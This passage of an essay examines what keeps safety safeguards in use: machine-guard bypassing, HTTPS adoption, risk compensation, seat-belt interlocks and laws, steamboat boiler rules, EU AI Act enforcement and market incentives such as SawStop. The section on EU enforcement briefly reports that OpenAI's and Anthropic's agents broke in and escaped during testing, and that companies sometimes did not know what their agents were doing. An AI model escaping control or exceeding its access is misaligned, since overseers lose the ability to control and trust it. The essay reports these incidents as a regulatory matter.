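The insurers' research institute, IFA, turned these findings into a method manufacturers can use before building a machine. The method has since become part of ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, and DGUV offers it as a free web application, *MaSeM*. To use it, someone who knows the machine lists its operating modes and protective devices, then every task a worker carries out in the area each device protects.

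For each task, the assessor asks whether the chosen mode permits it and whether a worker can do it without bypassing the device. According to IFA's *A new app* (2018), the machine is unsafe if the answer is no, whatever the rest of the assessment shows. The assessor then rates what a worker would gain from a bypass, such as faster work or a better view, and counts even a minor gain as an incentive.

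An invented lathe with an interlocked door shows how this works:

| Task | Permitted in this mode? | Possible without a bypass? | Gain from a bypass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a part | Yes | Yes | None | No incentive |
| Checking the first cut | Yes | Yes, through a small window | Much better view | Incentive; fit a larger window |
| Polishing a turning part by hand | No | No | The job becomes possible | Unsafe; provide a special mode or another machine |

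The method makes the designer think about the awkward jobs, which are when workers most often bypass safeguards, according to the German evidence. But it focuses on the burden of a safeguard and leaves out most other influences on the worker's choice, including the perceived danger and the chance of being caught. Two plants with identical lathes would get the same score even if one foreman checked the guards daily and the other handed out spare keys.

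Researchers in Quebec have built a broader version for machines already in use, with questions about behavior and company climate. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), five safety practitioners tried it on 18 machines and 37 activities in four plants and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82 percent. The trial used machines chosen because workers were already bypassing their safeguards, so it could not show whether the tool can tell these machines from ones whose safeguards are left alone. A better test would score new machines on delivery and check a year later which guards were still working.

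### How encryption became normal on the web

Encrypted web traffic is a success for the designers, and it has been measured. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, stops outsiders from reading or altering what passes between a browser and a website. In 2009 the vast majority of web content still traveled without it. Herley noted that Gmail and Facebook encrypted the password at login but little else. Users were supposed to look for a lock icon and work out for themselves when it should appear.

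Website owners had to do most of the work. They had to obtain a certificate, usually for a fee, then install it and remember to renew it. In December 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates to the public, with software that could request, install and renew them automatically. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million certificates covering 223 million domain names, according to *Let's Encrypt* (2019), an account by Josh Aas and colleagues, who helped build the service.

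Browser makers also discouraged unencrypted sites. In January 2017, Chrome began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. According to Google's figures, HTTPS accounted for 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome in 2015, depending on the operating system. The share reached 95 to 99 percent by about 2020 and has stayed near that level since.

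Site owners made the change, often through hosting companies that switched encryption on for all their customers at once, and visitors had to do almost nothing. Ease was only part of the reason, since a "Not secure" label works like a penalty. In the inequality, free certificates lowered c, while the label raised q·f, with a private company acting as the enforcer. Both happened within three years, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

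Now that encryption is nearly universal, a warning can be useful again. In October 2025 Google announced that, starting in October 2026, Chrome would by default ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS for the first time. In its trials the median user saw less than one such warning a week. This reverses the situation Herley described, in which people learned to ignore warnings because harmless sites kept triggering them.

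A website that uses encryption can still be fraudulent, however. Fraudsters can get free certificates too, and by 2023 Google reported that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. In a 2021 Google study, only 11 percent of participants correctly understood what the lock icon meant. Many people took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy, so Chrome replaced the lock with a neutral symbol.

### Whether people use up the safety they gain

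The main objection to the designers' view is that people tend to take more risk once they are protected, a tendency called risk compensation. An easy safeguard might therefore stay switched on for decades without making anyone safer.

The miner's safety lamp is an old example. Coal seams give off methane, which an open flame can ignite. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed the flame in fine wire gauze, which carried off so much heat that the flame could not ignite the gas outside. Mine owners then used the lamp to work seams that had been too gassy to mine safely before, and some relied on it instead of improving ventilation. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that mining accidents in Northumberland and Durham had killed 538 people in the 18 years after the lamp arrived, compared with 447 in the 18 years before.

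The 20 percent rise in deaths does not show that the lamp made mining more dangerous, because the coalfield was expanding and deaths per ton of coal may well have fallen. The lamp also had defects. Its poor light tempted miners to remove the gauze, and a strong draft could drive the flame through the gauze. Some of the deaths may therefore have happened because the lamp was poorly suited to the work. The case still shows that the people who decide how to use extra safety need not be the ones at risk. The owners gained the coal from gassy seams where the miners faced explosions.

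Peltzman made a much stronger claim about cars in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used data from 1947 to 1965 to project how many people would have died on American roads without the safety rules of the late 1960s. Total deaths were about as high as projected, with fewer among car occupants but more among pedestrians. He concluded that better-protected drivers had become less careful, which canceled out the whole benefit of the rules.

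The injury researcher Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's figures included motorcycles, which the rules did not cover and which were becoming more popular. Drivers also seem unlikely to take enough extra risk to cancel out their own protection. If a seat belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45 percent, a driver would have to get into 82 percent more equally severe crashes to lose the benefit. But the driver's belt does nothing to protect pedestrians, so even a small increase in careless driving would harm them. The pedestrian figures are therefore the best place to look for risk compensation.

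Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). Because states passed these laws at different times, Cohen and Einav could separate the effect of wearing belts from other trends. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it endangered people outside the car. The reduction was clearly smaller than the government's estimates, possibly because the drivers who hold out longest against belts also crash more.

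Other safeguards do seem to change behavior. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cabs with antilock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. The psychologists Martin Aschenbrenner and Bernhard Biehl found that these cabs had about as many accidents as the others, and that their drivers drove more aggressively. Unlike a seat belt, which feels the same at any speed, antilock brakes have an effect that taxi drivers can feel and use to reach the next fare sooner.

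In a 2000 review in *Injury Prevention*, James Hedlund suggested that people are more likely to compensate for a safeguard when they notice it, when it affects them directly, when they can gain from taking more risk, and when nothing stops them. The Davy lamp met all four conditions for the mine owners, which may be why it fits the theory much better than the seat belt does.

Risk compensation therefore weakens the designers' case but does not overturn it. It can also be a reasonable choice. People now bank and shop online partly because encryption makes it safer, and few would want to give that up so that fewer card numbers are sent over the internet. Risk compensation becomes a problem when one person gets the benefit and another bears the added risk.

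### Who pays for a better guard

The evidence from factories and the web supports the designers' view that people mostly don't bypass a safeguard when they can do the whole job with it in place, including the awkward parts. Designers sometimes claim more than this. Someone also has to pay for a machine that works this way, and the person choosing the machine is rarely the operator who loses 30 seconds at every intervention.

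In more than half of the cases inspectors documented for the 2006 German study, the company had ignored the wishes of operators and maintenance staff when it bought the machine. Nearly a third of the machines had safety design faults that the company had never complained about to the manufacturer. In the newer survey, 65.2 percent of respondents from large companies said their company took bypassing into account when buying machinery, compared with 34 percent of those from firms with fewer than 50 employees. Estimated bypassing was also lower in the large companies, at 23.1 percent of machines compared with 37.1 percent in the small firms.

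European law requires manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. In KANBrief, Apfeld argues that when a guard obstructs the work, its bypass is foreseeable, so responsibility cannot rest with the operator alone. Yet half of the bypassed machines carried the CE mark, which suggests that many manufacturers were interpreting this duty loosely or neglecting it. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's own technicians had shown staff how to bypass the guard, and in ten the machine had come with the means to do so, such as a key or a code.

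The safety professionals in the newer survey also wanted more than better design. Their most popular remedy was intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine (72.4 percent), followed by a clear commitment from management (66.9 percent). More of them wanted tougher action against bypassing (48.8 percent) than safeguards that are easier to operate (41.5 percent). Stefan Otto, the IFA specialist who wrote up the survey, told EUROGIP that superiors remain the best protection until user-friendly, tamper-proof devices reach every workplace.

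## The view that safeguards last when outside rules enforce them

A factory that pays extra for machines with well-designed guards has higher costs than a competitor that buys cheaper machines. Supporters of outside rules doubt that good design can survive this kind of competition on its own. They want someone other than the user or the firm to require the safeguard and penalize whoever leaves it out. This would raise q and f in the inequality c < p·h + q·f.

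An invented example shows why they want a rule to bind competitors alike. Two firms each earn $10 million a year before paying for safety. A safeguard costs $2 million, and a firm without it expects to lose $3 million a year to accidents, so a firm with no competitor would keep it. But if one firm drops the safeguard while the other keeps it, the first can cut its prices and take $3 million of profit from the second. Each firm's yearly profit then depends on what both do:

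| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it | $8 million | $5 million |
| Firm drops it | $10 million | $7 million |

A firm earns $2 million more by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn $7 million each, when they would have earned $8 million each if both had kept it. An expected penalty of more than $2 million would make keeping the safeguard more profitable for both. This is one reason companies, including some AI developers, ask governments to regulate their industry. A $20 million fine imposed on one offender in twenty would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be only $1 million.

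A law can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt, while liability makes a firm pay for the harm afterward. Liability deters less when the possible harm exceeds what the firm owns. A firm worth $100 million that risks doing $1 billion of damage can lose only a tenth of that. Insurers can charge for such a risk in advance, but insurance, like law, depends on someone checking that the safeguard is in use. *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems*, from the early 1980s, describes American insurers that took up to 30 percent off medical or injury premiums for cars with air bags or automatic belts. Offering the same discount for ordinary belts was harder, because an insurer could not easily check who wore them.

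### The car that would not start

Seat belts are a good test of this view because American governments tried two kinds of compulsion on the same safeguard about a decade apart. New cars had to have belts from 1968, but most people didn't wear them, and advertising campaigns made little difference, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). NHTSA wanted air bags or automatic belts. From January 1972 it let carmakers install either one of these or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted, and nearly all of them chose the light and buzzer.

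When air bags fell behind schedule, NHTSA turned to the interlock as a stopgap. From August 1973, new cars without automatic protection would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or buckled the belt. NHTSA required that order to prevent the tricks drivers had used to silence the buzzer.

NHTSA had tested the idea very little. In the one study it had funded, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 23 percent of trips with no reminder, about 50 percent with a buzzer and 56 percent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system they had tried if it were in their own car. An insurance-industry study of private cars had already found no detectable benefit from the buzzer. The two studies probably differed because people tamper less with rented cars.

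On the road, the interlock initially did much better than this test had suggested. Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, compared drivers at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas:

| Model year and system | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973, light and buzzer | 28% |
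| 1974, interlock | 59% |

The gap was even wider in the share of drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts, which was 7 percent in 1973 cars and 48 percent in 1974 cars.

*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports a larger study, run for NHTSA in 19 cities. Observers stood at intersections and noted license plates to confirm each car's model year from state records. Between February and October 1974, an average of 67 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt. But among drivers and front passengers together in these cars, use fell from 76 percent in February to 51 percent in October, while in 1973 cars it stayed between 24 and 28 percent.

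Telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars help explain the decline. A third said someone had disabled the interlock, most often by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13 percent got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their backs or starting the engine without sitting down. The remaining 54 percent did neither, which is close to the share of people wearing belts in October.

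Some of the effect lasted. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* reports a later NHTSA count of about 54,000 drivers in 11 cities, in which 29.2 percent of those in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 19.8 percent of those in 1977 cars. By then many of the interlocks no longer worked.

Some of the trouble came from poor design. Only 31 percent of the drivers in the telephone survey called the shoulder belt comfortable. Almost one in five had experienced an interlock fault, most often a car that would not start even though the belt was fastened, and about half of those cars still had the problem. By the fourth quarter of 1974, belt use was 38 percent in Chryslers, whose belts drew the most complaints, and 59 percent in foreign cars under the same rule. Foreign cars were often smaller, and people in small cars wore belts more anyway, but the difference fits the designers' view that a safeguard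 lasts longer when it is easy to use.

### Why Congress banned the interlock

Many people who wore their belts also disliked the interlock. Of the drivers Westefeld and Phillips interviewed, 59 percent had an unfavorable impression of it, as did 41 percent of those who usually wore both belts. The interlock checked every driver's belts at every start, and when it failed, it could leave a belted driver stuck in a parking lot.

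Other opponents objected on principle. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly accepted the warning light as "harmless and probably helpful", but did not think the government should be able to stop her from starting her own car. She argued in *Auto Seat Belts* that people who don't wear belts endanger only themselves. But unbelted passengers can also endanger others. The Transportation Research Board cites a Japanese study of injury crashes in which unbelted passengers in the back raised the risk of death for belted people in front nearly fivefold. An American study found an increase of only about 4 percent across all crashes, but nearly 30 percent in severe frontal ones.

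In 1974, about a year after the interlock requirement took effect, Congress ended it in response to the complaints. The new law also barred NHTSA from ever requiring interlocks, or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA replaced the interlock with the short chime and light that made no measurable difference at Phoenix airport.

The public backlash ended the interlock requirement and also left NHTSA with fewer powers than it had before the rule. When a petitioner asked the agency in 1998 to require better seat-belt reminders, it replied that it had no authority to require a sound longer than eight seconds. Congress did not lift that limit until 2012.

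### How belt laws succeeded

In the early 1980s, a law requiring people to wear seat belts looked even less likely to survive. No state had one for drivers, and more than three-quarters of Americans in one poll opposed the idea. Over half the states had recently repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, despite solid evidence that helmets saved lives. *Alternatives to Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems* concluded that belt laws seemed "unrealistic" in that political climate.

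The same work also showed that such laws could succeed. In the Australian state of Victoria, which passed the first one, 70 to 80 percent of people wore belts, and deaths fell by 20 percent in urban crashes and 10 percent in rural ones. Belt use in New Zealand reached 80 to 90 percent within four years. It reached only 40 to 50 percent in Ontario and Quebec, whose laws exempted shoulder belts because people found them uncomfortable.

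New York passed the first American belt law for drivers in 1984. That year the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to fit air bags or automatic belts, starting with 1987 models. She offered to cancel the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers a strong reason to support such laws, and they set up an organization, Traffic Safety Now, to lobby for them. The states did not meet Dole's condition, so the country got both the laws and the automatic protection.

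By 1992, 42 states and the District of Columbia had seat belt laws. Seat belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992 and 75 percent in 2002, and by 2024 it had reached 91.2 percent among adults in front seats. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their states' laws in 1986, but both states later brought them back.

Differences between the states suggest that enforcement mattered. In 2002, seat belt use averaged 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69 percent in the others. Police in those other states needed another reason to stop the car, except in New Hampshire, which didn't require adults to wear belts. In the late 1990s, belt use averaged 6 percentage points higher in states where the fine and court costs totaled at least $30. A study in North Carolina found that injuries fell more when police issued tickets than when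 they gave warnings.

States with strict laws may have had more cautious drivers, so these gaps probably overstate what enforcement achieved. Seat belts had also become more comfortable since the 1970s. But the Transportation Research Board attributes most of the gains of the 1990s to stronger laws and well-publicized police campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket", which began in North Carolina in 1993.

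The expected cost of a fine cannot explain all of this. If buckling up takes ten seconds and costs a driver 15 cents of time, as in the earlier example, a $30 fine outweighs it only if police ticket more than one unbelted trip in 200. For someone who makes 800 unbelted trips a year, that means more than four tickets annually. Few drivers can have faced odds that high. Publicity may have made tickets seem more likely than they were, and many people obey a law because it is the law. Buckling up also becomes less of a burden once it is a habit.

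Unlike the interlock, belt laws imposed nothing on people who already wore belts, and they had the support of a large industry. But the interlock partly succeeded, since it raised belt use sharply while it worked. The board concluded that regulators had introduced it too fast, without adequate trials and before the public was convinced that belts were worthwhile.

An interlock might last longer today, because most drivers would never notice it. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a test of a milder version, which lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear until people buckle up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tried it on 32 volunteers in Maryland who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a seat belt, and concluded that it could raise belt use. The trial was small, and volunteers driving a borrowed car had little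 reason to disable the interlock.

### Steamboats and their safety valves

Rules for steam boilers took longer to get right. Boilers on early American steamboats had a valve that opened when the steam pressure rose too high, but crews who wanted more speed weighted the valve or tied it shut. The US commissioner of patents counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, with 2,563 deaths.

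Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. The law required owners to have boilers inspected every six months and to employ experienced engineers, but it did not define what made a boiler safe or an engineer competent. The owner paid the inspector for each visit. Boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law for passenger steamers. It set a maximum pressure, required a yearly test of each boiler with pressurized water, and created a federal inspection service that also licensed engineers and pilots. Inspectors could secure a safety valve beyond the crew's control. Deaths from explosions fell in the following years.

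The 1852 law succeeded partly through design, by making safeguards harder to bypass. But it could not control everything a captain did under commercial pressure. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. Its legal capacity was 376, but it was carrying about 2,000 people because the government paid for each soldier. A few days earlier, the captain had settled for a quick patch on a leaking boiler to avoid losing these passengers to another boat.

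Factory boilers were outside the federal law. In 1866 businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to examine them. Mechanical engineers later wrote detailed standards for building boilers. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, Massachusetts wrote its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code about ten years after the explosion, and states and cities gradually made it law. This took much longer than passing a statute, but it gave inspectors specific requirements to check.

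### Rules as a brake on AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list steamboats, garment factories, meatpacking, mining and early aviation as industries in which competition drove safety down. In each case, they argue, companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and customers could not judge how safe a product was. Once regulation made companies bear that cost, competition stopped driving safety down. They expect the same remedy to work for AI if regulators apply it separately in each field.

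Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that rules already slow the spread of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Part of their evidence is their earlier survey of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing does not reveal. They say regulation often enforces this caution, citing the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act.

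Their own example of a dangerous failure shows that the brake does not always work. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In practice, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals were already using the tool when researchers discovered this. The survey of prediction systems also has a weakness as evidence for regulation, since an agency might keep a simple old model because it is cheap and familiar.

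Self-driving cars support the argument better. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise, owned by General Motors, fell behind its more careful rival Waymo in large part because it lost its license. Regulators could act because a car crash is visible and it is usually clear which company's car was involved. Their counterexample is social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so their theory predicts that regulation will protect people unevenly.

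Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the same two authors, also argues against rules that go too far, such as stopping companies from releasing AI models because of harms that have not yet happened. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Like the interlock, these restrictions got in the way of many people who were doing nothing wrong. Court rulings and the government itself eventually undid them, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

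Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defenses, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. But they concede that ordinary policymaking in the United States has achieved little. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and auditing requirements for AI companies. This weakens their case, because a race to the bottom ends only after somebody passes and enforces a rule.

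### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI by law, but some of its main requirements have yet to take effect. It bans a few practices and sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Its strictest remaining requirements cover "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery.

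In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new timetable:

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans, including social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for those makers; duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
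| December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys |

The omnibus took effect six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have applied. Those duties were not yet in force when Narayanan and Kapoor cited the AI Act as a limit on risky uses, and companies now do not have to meet any of them until the end of 2027. Some firms may have become more careful in advance, but so far the rules for high-risk uses have restrained companies mainly through the prospect of enforcement.

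Officially, the main reason for the delay was that Europe was not ready. The Act relies on technical standards to spell out what its general requirements mean in practice, much as the boiler laws came to rely on engineering codes. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Some countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the law.

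Cost played a part as well. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) says the extension was also meant to give businesses more time to prepare. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a company that must comply without knowing the standard may spend heavily on the wrong thing. Still, lawmakers could have kept the deadline and told regulators to be lenient at first. Instead, they lifted the duties for well over a year, leaving people who apply for jobs or loans without that protection.

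The delay may have effects that last beyond the new deadline. A high-risk system on the market before its deadline generally falls under the rules only if its maker later changes the design significantly, though different rules apply to systems for public authorities. A company that sells a system before the postponed deadline can therefore avoid the duties for as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged.

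But this retreat was much milder than the one over the interlock, when Congress took away the regulator's power altogether. European lawmakers set fixed new dates that do not depend on when the standards are finished, and they tightened the law elsewhere. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards against it. On the same date, older generators lost their exemption from the duty to mark their output as artificial in machine-readable form.

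Lawmakers thus moved quickly against a harm that the public could see and found repellent, but postponed the broad high-risk duties, which cover harms such as unfair hiring that victims may never discover. This fits the pessimists' claim that people defend a safeguard less when the effects of leaving it out are hard to see. One law can't prove the claim, especially since the postponed duties also needed far more preparation.

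### Using the new powers

The European Commission gained powers over makers of general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can examine their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Suppose a company with €50 billion in yearly sales could avoid a €500 million delay by skipping a required safety test. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, so the fine alone would deter the company only if it thought the chance of having to pay was greater than one in three. Losing access to the market could cost far more, so that power is the stronger deterrent if companies believe the Commission would use it.

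Within months, the EU's AI rules faced what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called their first enforcement test. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information. In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the office had sent them more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that depends on company reports cannot penalize incidents the companies have missed.

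It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who argue that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

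Those people told Bloomberg in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Enforcement could also cause political problems, because President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

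## The view that commercial interest protects safeguards

Outside rules depend on governments that may be slow or unwilling to enforce them, so some people put more trust in a company's own interest. A firm that has an accident can lose its customers, its best staff, its insurance cover and its permission to operate. Any of these may be worth far more than the safeguard that would have prevented the accident. A firm that plans years ahead should then pay for safety even if nobody requires it, because the firm itself bears much of the harm h in the inequality c < p·h + q·f.

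*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the economic reasoning. Buyers who know how safe each product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. A company that sells a dangerous product also damages its reputation and invites lawsuits and new regulation. Askell and colleagues, who then worked at OpenAI, add that companies consist of people, most of whom don't want to hurt anyone. They therefore regard a company interested only in profit as a worst case.

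The safety record of US airlines seems to support this view. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018, according to official figures cited in a Senate Commerce Committee report. Airlines have good reason to fear a crash, but they are also strictly regulated, so the figure can't show which of the two caused the decline.

### Safeguards that made the product better

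The best examples are safeguards that earn money even when nothing goes wrong. In the 1860s, brakemen stopped American trains by turning a handwheel on each car, often while standing on the roof. In 1869, George Westinghouse patented an air brake that let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. In his improved version, compressed air in a pipe along the train fills a reservoir on every car and holds the brakes off. If the pressure drops, because the engineer lets air out or the train breaks in two, the air in the reservoirs applies the brakes, so a leak stops the train instead of leaving it without brakes.

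Trains that could stop quickly could also be longer and run faster, so railroads profited from the brake even when there was no emergency. Elisha Otis's elevator brake of the 1850s also benefited landlords. If the hoisting rope went slack, a spring pushed catches into toothed rails on either side of the platform. In 1854 Otis stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York while an assistant cut the rope, and the platform dropped only a few inches. Tenants had disliked climbing more than a few flights of stairs. Once they trusted elevators, the upper floors became valuable, and a landlord who removed the brake would have had trouble renting them.

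Even the air brake did not spread to every train without a law. Railroads soon put it on passenger trains but were much slower to fit it to freight cars, which traveled over many companies' lines. One car without an air pipe cut off the brakes on every car behind it, so a railroad gained little from equipping its own cars until other railroads did the same. The people in danger on freight trains were mostly brakemen, not passengers who could choose another line. In 1893 Congress passed a law requiring air brakes and automatic couplers on all trains from 1900, and accidents fell sharply in the early twentieth century.

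### The race to the top in AI

Anthropic has made a version of this argument part of its strategy. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as a company value and claims that "the market agrees" that building secure and reliable systems is a shared responsibility. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Anthropic hoped its first frontier safety framework would encourage competitors to introduce similar ones. Companies would then have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them, and the frameworks might become industry standards or shape future laws.

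AI safety has a counterpart to the air brake. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) points out that some methods for making models safer also make them more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anthropic thought that showing the commercial value of such work might persuade other developers to invest in it. But it also warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems.

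Competitors did follow Anthropic, at least in publishing written policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Competition was not the only reason. Companies had also made a pledge to governments at a summit in Seoul, and Meta published its framework in the month that pledge fell due, 17 months after Anthropic's.

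The essay *Don’t rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition can improve safety when customers are upset. It gives the example of a chief executive who promised on a Sunday to fix a model's faults as soon as possible, some of them that day. But customers are unlikely to complain about a weakness they cannot see, such as poor security around the model itself.

### When buyers cannot tell

Commercial interest protects a safeguard only when buyers can recognize the safer product, people can trace harm to the company that caused it, and the harm comes soon enough to matter to whoever makes the decision. If a firm discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a loss of $100 million two years away counts as about $83 million today, but the same loss 20 years away counts as only about $15 million.

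The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 why it matters that buyers can judge quality. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", a car with hidden faults, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less. In the end there may be only lemons for sale, although many buyers would pay more for a good car.

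Safe products can disappear in the same way. Suppose a safe machine costs $1,200 to make and is worth $1,500 to a buyer who knows it is safe. A dangerous one costs $900 and is worth $1,000. If half the machines are safe but buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most $1,250. The safe machine then earns its maker $50 and the dangerous one $350, so manufacturers have a reason to switch to the dangerous one. Once fewer than 40 percent of machines are safe, the price falls below $1,200 and the safe ones lose money. Warranties, trusted brands and independent tests can stop this by showing buyers which machines are safe.

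Askell and colleagues expect AI buyers to have little of this information. Passengers cannot inspect the software that helps fly their plane, and complex AI models are hard to assess even for the companies that build them. A developer that overestimates the safety of its model will spend too little on safeguards, even if it greatly fears an accident. Waiting to see which systems fail does not help buyers if the first failure is a catastrophe. Some victims are also not customers. If a court buys a biased program to predict who will reoffend, defendants suffer and the court may not notice.

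### Saws that stop on contact with skin

Buyers of table saws can easily see how a better safeguard would benefit them. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker, invented a saw that carries a small electrical signal on its blade. Touching the blade changes the signal, and a spring drives a block of aluminum into the teeth, which stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. Gass demonstrated the saw with a hot dog, and the blade nicked it before stopping.

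Gass offered to license his saw brake to the big toolmakers, but they did not adopt it. They objected to the royalties, the cost of redesigning their saws, and false alarms, which ruin the brake and often the blade. Gass has argued that they also feared lawsuits, because once some saws had the brake, anyone injured on a saw without one could claim that it was defective. If he is right, liability gave each company a reason not to adopt the safeguard first.

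Gass and his partners founded SawStop and sold the saws themselves. Enough woodworkers paid the higher price to keep the company in business, but most table saws still lacked the brake. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* cites an estimate that contact with table-saw blades causes 54,850 injuries a year among Americans, including 4,000 amputations, and costs society more than $4 billion, or about $73,000 per injury. Victims, employers and health insurers bear most of this cost, and people often blame the user's carelessness rather than the saw. Courts can shift some of the cost to the manufacturer, as a Boston jury did in 2010 when it awarded $1.5 million to a man injured on a Ryobi saw. But an occasional award of that size may cost less than redesigning every model.

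SawStop also sought government regulation. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (CPSC, 2023) recounts that Gass and others petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a performance standard in April 2003. The agency began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023, but never issued a final rule. In August 2025, under new leadership, CPSC (2025) announced that it would withdraw several rules that did not fit its priorities and "fail to advance safety". The withdrawal became official that September, more than 22 years after the petition.

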